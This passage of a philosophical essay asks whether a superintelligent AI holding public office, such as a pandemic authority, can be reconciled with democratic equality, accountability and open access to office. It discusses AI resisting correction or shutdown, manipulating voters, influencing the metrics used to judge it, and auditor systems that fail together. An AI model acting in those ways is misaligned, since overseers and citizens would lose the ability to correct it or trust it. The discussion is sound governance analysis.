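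Rost also too quickly treats comprehending, evaluating and contesting as one ability. Someone who can't solve a difficult sudoku can still check a finished one quickly. Similarly, legislators can count deaths without understanding an epidemic model, and they can refuse to renew a mandate without understanding the AI that holds it. Overseers would lose all three abilities if the AI set out to deceive and resist them, but Rost assumes a system that is trying to do its job.

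People who can't understand a superintelligence might be able to rely on its good track record instead. Rost thinks the most promising version of this idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People would only have to see that it helped. But a superintelligence would change conditions so much that nobody could easily tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. People might then have to ask the superintelligence whether those measures still tracked what they cared about.

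The first difficulty is partly a matter of design. A country could choose half of its regions by lot, leave their outbreaks to human health agencies, and compare the death rates. The comparison would be rough, because infections cross regional borders, and the worse-governed regions would pay for it. It would work better for routine decisions, such as when to order flu vaccine, than for rare ones. A system with a one-in-four chance of causing a disaster in each pandemic would still have the following chance of getting through ten pandemics without one:

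(3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

or about 6 percent. Ten successes might take centuries to accumulate, and they would be only fairly good evidence that the risk was below one in four. A record of results also reveals little about reasons. The authority that bought its owner's vaccine in a tie would have the same record as one that had drawn lots.

Other AI systems might supply the understanding that humans lack. Rost considers only a single system, for simplicity, but suggests that a workable arrangement would probably need several that check one another. Suppose three AI auditors review the pandemic authority's orders, and each misses a serious fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fault one time in a thousand. If they make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, all three might miss it one time in ten, and the second and third auditors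 would add nothing.

When the auditors disagree, people who cannot follow the authority's reasoning will not be able to tell which auditor is right, but they may not need to. The law could send any order that an auditor disputes back to the legislature, or apply a simpler rule written by humans until the auditors agree. Either provision would let people act on the disagreement without understanding the argument. However, a single auditor could then delay urgent orders by refusing to agree, and so gain a good deal of power itself.

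Rival systems could therefore make a superintelligence safer to rely on without giving people any more control over it. If machines made the orders, reviewed them and settled every dispute, the machines would be accountable to one another, and a resident would have nobody to appeal to on equal terms. Track records and auditors are a reasonable substitute for understanding when the task is narrow and people can measure the results themselves. They would work poorly under the sovereign, because it would influence everything people might use to measure its performance.

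### Electing a superintelligence

People often accept the authority of someone they have chosen to act for them. Ingham reports that Kolodny once used this idea to explain how officials and citizens can be equals. A client is not her lawyer's inferior, and citizens likewise delegate their power to representatives. Ingham answers that the delegation is mostly a metaphor. Citizens who voted for a losing candidate delegated nothing to the winner, and even the winner's supporters had to choose someone. In his example, which is close to Sharp's bondsmen, a slave's owner dies and leaves a will that lets the slave choose among several new owners, but whoever he chooses will be his master.

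A client differs from a slave in more than having a choice. She tells her lawyer what she wants, can dismiss him at any time, and can often do without a lawyer. Citizens are somewhere between the client and the slave. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives people good reasons to prefer representative government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but that officials' wide discretion between elections is inherently hard to reconcile with equality. A task-bound authority could be more like the lawyer than most politicians are if a legislature set its goals and could dismiss it in any week, but an individual resident could not dismiss it alone.

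How much discretion people can delegate also depends on what counts as following their will. In his replies to critics, Kolodny says that democratic representatives should normally pursue the aims that voters could have predicted at the election, though they may also act on what voters will want at the next election. Representatives may try to change people's minds by rational argument, but if they clearly fail, going ahead anyway would be undemocratic.

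Suppose a candidate promises only to do whatever she independently judges to be correct. Kolodny concedes that if voters elected her precisely for that reason, whatever policies she might favor, then following her own judgment might count as doing the People's will. He calls this a "big 'if'" because real voters would have some idea of what she favored and would vote partly on that basis.

This condition might be easier for a superintelligence to meet than for a politician. Voters might have no idea what it would decide about school closures and choose it only because they thought it would decide well. Kolodny regards such a case as highly unrealistic for human candidates, but his concession could allow an elected AI to ignore public opinion. Many voters would still guess what it would decide, though. If tests had shown that a system tended to recommend higher taxes, some people would vote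 for or against it because of this, and its victory would no longer reflect only trust in its judgment.

Elections would also have to continue, because if voters once gave a superintelligence final authority forever, people who grew up later would live under a choice they had no part in. But if later voters could remove it, it would not be a sovereign as defined here. Even with elections, a system that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything might win every time. Kolodny allows persuasion by rational argument but not manipulation, and voters who always ended up agreeing with the AI could not easily tell whether it had reasoned with them or manipulated them.

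Ingham suggests in a footnote that a representative of this kind may have arbitrary power, because she is not supposed to respond to outside incentives. On his view, an elected AI that followed only its own judgment might rank above citizens, even if Kolodny's view implies that it was doing their will. Ingham's view seems to describe daily life under such a system better, since people would still have reason to adapt to the AI's values between elections.

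Kolodny's concession also does not mean that good explanations can replace elections. He describes an autocrat who explains the reasons for and against each decision, encourages a lively public debate, and then does what he thinks best. His subjects might understand policy better than the citizens of most democracies do. They would have transparency and some of the answerability that accountability requires, but they could not sanction him or appeal his decisions.

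### Correction and shutdown

Rost's corrigibility dimension covers the most drastic sanctions. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown even when it has incentives to resist. He adds that the humans in charge of the override must have the abilities needed to use it. For example, they couldn't use a shutdown procedure that only the AI understood.

It is unclear how anything so capable could be corrigible. It might want to accept correction, but then engineers would already have solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a superintelligence. Or it might be too weak to resist, in which case it would hardly be a superintelligence. Rost suggests that it might decide for itself to accept correction because it could not govern well without people's trust. People could then shut it down, but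 only because it let them, so this would not satisfy republicans.

A mandate that lapses without renewal at least makes correction easier, because legislators can end it by doing nothing. This works only if hospitals and police then stop following the AI's orders and can manage without it. After twenty years, there might be no one left who knew how to plan a vaccination campaign, and the legislature could not safely shut the system down, even though it had the legal power to. A country could guard against this by having human officials run the response without the AI for one week every year. If the week went badly, that would be an early warning that the legislature was losing its practical ability to end the mandate.

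Who controls the switch also matters. If three engineers could turn the authority off, they could demand changes in return for leaving it on, and residents would have new superiors whom nobody had elected. If only a legislature could order the shutdown, the engineers would be carrying out a decision that every voter had some opportunity to influence. But the shutdown would be slower, which could be disastrous if the system were doing serious harm. The engineers might therefore be allowed to pause it for a few days in an emergency, while only the legislature could decide whether to end its mandate or restart it.

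### Holding the company to account instead

Much of what people call AI accountability concerns the companies that build AI, not the systems themselves. Either can be held to account without the other. A court might fine a developer for a fault in the pandemic authority, but a family quarantined because of that fault would still need someone to lift the order. Conversely, a legislature might replace the system every year while the same company wrote the instructions for each new one. Lazar thinks explanations of automated decisions must identify what particular people contributed, because people can easily hide their responsibility in complicated systems.

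The measures companies and governments adopted in 2026 mostly dealt with developers. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing was voluntary and no court can enforce the accord, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk its reputation but not a penalty. A legal duty to undergo audits would be stronger, because a regulator could punish a company that refused access or hid what the auditor found.

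OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Better oversight of the company may not make up for this loss of transparency in the system itself. An embedded evaluator can find out whether engineers ran the safety tests they promised and whether managers ignored the results. But if she cannot follow the system's reasoning, she may still be unable to tell a parent why it closed the school.

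## Whether authority can be open to all when no human can hold it

A parent who dislikes how officials decide on school closures can try to become one of those officials, or she can try to influence them with her vote. When people say that power should be open to all, they may mean either opportunity. If a superintelligence were in charge of pandemic response, people would lose the chance to hold that position, since no human could do the job as well, but they might still be able to influence its decisions by voting.

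### Four meanings of openness

Viehoff makes a similar distinction in a footnote. If a citizen has to register in January to vote in June, she has only an opportunity to acquire influence in January. If she never registers, she has no influence in June. Likewise, a chance to become an official is only a chance to acquire power, and it gives no power to people who try and fail.

A society can offer this chance in several ways. It can give a post to the most talented applicant, whatever her family or religion. It can hold a lottery, so that everyone is equally likely to get the post. Or it can have citizens take turns. In the *Politics*, Aristotle describes free citizens who rule and are ruled in turn, and he thinks they learn how to rule by being ruled. Kolodny's Equal Influence is a fourth kind of openness, which concerns how power is used rather than who holds it.

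Openness to talent is probably the most familiar of these ideas. Wolff's *Equality and Hierarchy* describes a common argument that a hierarchy of status and reward is justifiable if it serves a legitimate social purpose and everyone has a genuinely equal opportunity to rise in it. Elections are also supposed to reward talent. Ingham cites Bernard Manin's "principle of distinction", the belief among the founders of representative government that power should go to the wisest and most virtuous. Anyone who votes for the more competent candidate accepts a mild version of this principle.

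### Ingham's dilemma and the overseer lottery

Ingham considers whether equal opportunity for office could explain why elected officials are not their constituents' superiors. If it means that equally motivated citizens have equal prospects of winning, elections could not provide it even in ideal conditions, because charm, good looks and a talent for speaking win votes. A random draw would do better. John Rawls proposed a less demanding version, in which people with similar abilities and motivation have roughly the same chance. Elections might satisfy this version, but so might choosing legislators by examination, so it gives no reason to prefer elections to examinations.

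Some egalitarians would accept the demanding version and choose officials by lot. Ingham quotes an example of Anderson's against the idea that a fair procedure is enough. A fair lottery makes one person the overseer of a plantation, and the losers have to work in gangs under his arbitrary command. They are still inferiors, just as servants chosen by lot at birth would be. Repeating the lottery every year would shorten each overseer's rule, but he could still do as he liked with the others until the next draw.

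A fair chance of getting a post cannot make its powers acceptable, but fair access may still matter when the powers are already acceptable. Suppose a city gave its vaccine commissioner a narrow mandate and reviewed his decisions carefully, but let only men apply for the job. Women would have a complaint that had nothing to do with how much power the commissioner had.

### An office that no human can hold

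Suppose a legislature fills the post of pandemic authority by an examination open to humans and machines, and the superintelligence comes first every time. This satisfies Rawls's version of equal opportunity, because any human as capable as the superintelligence would have the same chance of winning, even though no such human exists. Human applicants would have no complaint about the examination, but the post would be as closed to them as if the law reserved it for machines.

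A lottery among citizens would put a human in charge, so the country would no longer have a superintelligent authority. The citizens would not necessarily gain much from it either. If a country of ten million adults draws one person a year, each citizen's chance of holding the post at some time in sixty years is

60/10,000,000 = 0.000006

or six in a million. Few people would notice the loss of such a small chance, and if they objected to the machine, it would probably be for some other reason.

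Taking turns has a similar problem with numbers. Sixty years contain about 21,900 days, so to give ten million people one day each in office, the country would need about

10,000,000/21,900 ≈ 457

posts that changed hands every day. Jury service can work roughly like this, but nobody could manage an epidemic for a single day and then leave it to a stranger. Humans and the superintelligence could instead take turns of a year, but people who fell ill in a human year would be more likely to die.

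Aristotle saw that taking turns in office makes most sense among people of roughly equal ability. He imagined someone so superior in virtue and political skill that he was like a god among men. He thought that asking such a person to share office would be like claiming to rule over Zeus, and that everyone else should gladly obey him as a permanent king. If the difference in ability is large enough, Aristotle's argument for taking turns therefore becomes an argument for a superintelligent sovereign. But if people value taking turns because nobody then spends long under anyone else's power, the ruler's ability is no reason to give it up.

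How much humans lose also depends on how many offices are closed to them. A task-bound authority would take only one job, so people could still become judges, mayors and ministers. The sovereign would leave people only the posts it chose to delegate, and it could take those posts back.

### Caste and cognitive enhancement

An office that no human can hold looks somewhat like a caste privilege, since people are born human and cannot change that. Viehoff quotes Anderson's anticaste principle, which prohibits consigning people "to inferior office on the basis of identities or statuses imputed at birth". A law that barred the children of cobblers from studying medicine would violate this principle, however good they were at science.

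The word "imputed" matters because the cobblers' children could become good doctors, and only their society's opinion of cobblers keeps them out. If humans really cannot do the superintelligence's job, they are excluded for lack of ability, as a blind person is excluded from driving a taxi. Being excluded from one post also doesn't force anyone into an inferior one, or give any human family a privilege that others lack. Viehoff uses "caste" more broadly than Anderson, to include people who sold themselves into temporary slavery to pay their debts, so a society with no hereditary rule might still have castes. But if the superintelligence ran only pandemic response, most of what makes a caste society oppressive would be missing.

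The comparison would become more accurate if humans were still excluded after the reason for excluding them was gone. A legislature might reserve an office for machines and keep the rule after some humans became good enough for the job. Or people might get so used to deferring to machines that nobody let human judges hear cases they could decide just as well. In both cases humans would lose offices because of their status.

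Cognitive enhancement could make some humans good enough to hold the office. If an implant gave a person the abilities of a superintelligence but cost as much as a house, rich families could buy their way into government, and everyone else would have human rulers where they previously had only a machine. If only natural persons can be superiors, as Kolodny holds, opening the office to humans this way would make the society less equal. A treatment that worked only before birth would be worse, because parents would decide which children could ever hold high office. The result would come very close to violating the anticaste principle.

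A government could avoid some of this by giving the implant to any adult who asked. People who did not want brain surgery would still be governed by those who had it, and Anderson's example of the overseer shows that an equal chance to get the implant would not make unlimited powers over them acceptable. If nearly everyone had the implant, citizens could take turns in office again, but the country would no longer need a superintelligence to govern it.

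### Equal Influence without human rulers

The best argument that a superintelligence's authority could still be open to everyone starts from the fact that elections give a few citizens far more power than the rest. Ingham quotes Ronald Dworkin's remark that nobody could therefore make power equal without "destroying representative government altogether". If a superintelligence held the highest offices, no citizen would need to hold that much power.

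Suppose the residents of a country vote on the pandemic authority's mandate, including which orders it may give, how many infections justify closing a school, and when its powers end. Everyone has one vote and the same opportunity to learn about the proposals and campaign for or against them, and the engineers cannot change the mandate on their own. If a resident has to stay at home under a quarantine order, no other person had more control over that order than she did, whereas in an ordinary democracy several hundred members of parliament would have had more. It is now an advantage that no human can hold the office, because none of her neighbors can use it to gain a higher status than hers.

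In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny accepts most of the premises of this argument, but he also thinks artificial agents can wrong people. So the argument shows at most that residents have no human superior. They could still object if the authority locked up healthy people.

The argument also depends on how much the votes decide. In Ingham's example of three people who vote by majority, each voter's choice changes the probability of approval by 1/2. Suppose that a superintelligence follows the majority with probability *q* and otherwise does what it thinks best, whatever the votes were. Each voter's power is then

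*q* × 1/2

If *q* is 1, each voter has a power of 0.5. If *q* is 0.1, each has 0.05, and if *q* is 0, each has none. The three voters are equal in every case, so all these systems satisfy Equal Influence, which sets no minimum. Anyone who thinks Equal Influence is enough has to add a requirement that the votes actually settle the mandate, and has to justify it by something other than equality among voters.

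One possible reason comes from Valliere's view that people can have collective complaints against hierarchies larger than any office. Perhaps humans could have such a complaint against a machine that ignored them all equally. This would stretch the idea, because other people are on top in the hierarchies Valliere mainly discusses, such as capitalism and patriarchy. But it fits the common reaction that something would be wrong with the ceremonial vote even though the vote would treat everyone alike.

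### AI rule as a form of epistocracy

Philosophers usually discuss epistocracy as a question of which humans should rule, but the arguments for it apply to machines too. According to the magazine Reason, the philosopher John Danaher likens "algocracy", or government by algorithm, to epistocracy. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI epistocracy.

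One objection that seems to fit this claim comes from David Estlund. As Viehoff explains it, a system that gives some citizens authority over others because they know better makes an invidious comparison, which must be justified to the people it ranks lower. A voting test, for example, ranks everyone who fails below those who pass. An AI that ruled everybody would not have to rank any citizen's judgment below another's, and being worse than a superintelligence at forecasting epidemics is much less insulting than being officially ranked below a neighbor.

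Estlund's later paper *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) raises a harder problem. He points out that democracy still subjects people to others, since voters in the minority have to obey laws they opposed. But it makes this subjection symmetrical, meaning that nobody has legal power over another person that the other does not also have over them. He asks whether a right to such symmetry could survive if some people were much better at making political decisions.

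Estlund compares this right with an adult's right to run her own life. Parents may overrule a young child when the child's judgment is poor enough and they can prevent serious mistakes. But a brilliant doctor may not take over a sensible patient's life just because she would run it better. Estlund suggests that there is probably also a threshold of competence, and that nobody may interfere with a person above it merely because the person interfering is more competent.

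If the same is true in politics, a superintelligence's enormous lead would not be enough to justify its rule. Its defenders would also have to show that human voters fell below some minimum standard. A country that had mishandled one epidemic after another might fall below that standard in public health but still run its schools well. The argument would then support authority over particular tasks, not a sovereign. Estlund notes that the case for overriding voters looks stronger than the case for overriding a person who manages her own life badly, because she mostly harms herself, while voters who choose badly harm other people. He does not conclude that epistocracy is justified, but he thinks defenders of democracy have to answer the argument from competence even if they base democracy on a right to equal power or an objection to hierarchy.

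Donahue's answer does not depend on how competent voters are. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from individuals, adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. If a country bans child labor after thirty years of strikes, sermons and lost elections, its citizens can be proud of having come to see that the practice was wrong and of having ended it. If a superintelligence had announced the right law on the first day, the children would have been much better off, but the country would have achieved little by obeying. Individual citizens could still be brave and generous in their own lives.

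Equal Influence does not guarantee this opportunity. Citizens could vote as equals for a one-sentence mandate, "Do what is right", and leave every later moral question to the machine. None of them would have a human superior, but as a people they would achieve almost nothing after that vote. Donahue's objection therefore gives us a reason to require that votes decide something substantial, a reason we could not get by comparing voters with one another.

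Moral achievement raises the same difficulty as self-government, because other people, here the children in the factories, may suffer for it. Donahue's objection is easier to accept where a people can achieve something without leaving anyone in serious danger for longer. If a superintelligence ran only pandemic response, citizens could still decide whose needs come first, share the burdens fairly, and work out the rest of their laws themselves. That might well be an adequate opportunity for moral achievement. Donahue himself means his argument to guide how people use digital technology in politics, however good it becomes at finding correct answers.

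### Opinions that the system helped to form

Equal votes are also worth less if the superintelligence does much to shape voters' opinions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that proposals to use language models to collect people's beliefs and find points of agreement overlook the power that shapes how people form opinions, express them and make them count. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review of a book that treats democracy as an information system, similarly objects that people form their preferences in the course of governing rather than arriving with preferences ready to be counted.

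Suppose that 40 percent of residents want the pandemic authority to have the power to close schools for a whole year. The authority sends everyone a monthly briefing, and each briefing persuades a tenth of the remaining opponents. After two months, support is

1 − 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.514

and the proposal passes. Everyone had one vote and read the same briefings, so no resident had more influence than any other. Kolodny's condition does refer to "informed, autonomous influence", but if the briefings made everybody less autonomous by the same amount, people would still be equal.

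The briefings might have been completely honest. Human health agencies also try to change people's minds, and nobody thinks a vote is worthless because the voters have learned something. But a system meant to do what people want can succeed by changing what they want, and the residents would need a way to notice if it did. They could choose a few thousand people by lot to get their information only from human agencies before the vote. If this group voted very differently from everyone else, the difference would suggest how much the briefings had mattered. It would not show whether the authority had persuaded people with good evidence or manipulated them, so someone would still have to read the briefings and check their claims.

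A task-bound authority could lose the right to send briefings about its own mandate, and newspapers, doctors and rival experts could provide them instead. This would not work with the sovereign. If it ran the schools and regulated the press, it would have helped to form the opinions of every group of voters.

### Attempts to ask the public

Developers have already asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited about 1,000 Americans for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants, chosen to roughly match the population in age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers then trained one model on the principles with broad support and another on Anthropic's own. About half of the ideas in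 the two sets overlapped, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024.

OpenAI's work began with pilot studies of a similar size, in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and proposed rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), which announced a major update to the document, describes these studies and says that OpenAI wants much broader public input in future.

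In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that the company had surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that their views largely agreed with the Spec, and adopted some changes where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80 percent. It adds that the participants were originally from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and use of AI, and that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in to help keep humanity in control of AI.

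These projects produced real changes, which is more than many public consultations do. But they gave the public far less than Equal Influence over the models. A thousand participants are about one in every eight million people in the world, and everyone else had no say. A developer could give everyone the same chance of taking part by choosing participants at random from the whole world, but the people who weren't chosen would still have no influence.

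The companies also kept the final decision. OpenAI said that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, but it wrote the rules that people commented on and chose which disagreements should lead to changes. Its finding that most participants agreed with the Spec is reassuring about the content of the rules, but it doesn't show that participants had control over them, since a tenant can agree with most of her landlord's decisions without having any say in them. This much public control may be enough for a writing assistant, but if a system could order a quarantine, residents would need a vote that bound the developer, even when the developer was sure they were wrong.

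### Equals in another relation

Kolodny's last tempering factor, equal standing in some other recognized relationship, could help even if nobody can hold the superintelligence's office. A teacher and a student, for example, are equal as citizens, but it is hard to find a similar relationship between a person and a superintelligence.

If Kolodny is right that nobody can be the equal, inferior or superior of an artificial agent, people cannot relate to a superintelligence as equals, but they don't need to, because it does not outrank them. If he is wrong and a superintelligence can be a superior, it could presumably also be an equal. The society would then have to recognize some relationship in which it was one.

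Citizenship, the obvious candidate, is hard to apply to a superintelligence that can copy itself. If it ran twenty million copies in a country with ten million voters, and each copy had a vote, it would win every election. If all the copies shared one vote, it would be formally equal to each human voter, but it could still campaign in twenty million conversations at once.

A resident and the pandemic authority might be equals in court. The resident could sue it for exceeding its mandate, and both would have to follow the same rules of evidence and obey the same judge. This would be valuable, but people can also sue an airline, and hardly anyone feels that this makes the airline their equal. The teacher and student also have ordinary lives outside the classroom, where neither is in charge. The pandemic authority might have something similar between epidemics if it worked in a hospital as one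 member of a team and a nurse could overrule it about her own patients.

The sovereign would never be off duty in this way. It could play chess with its subjects under the same rules, and perhaps make itself weak enough to lose sometimes. But they would still be its subjects when the game ended, as courtiers were after playing chess with a king.
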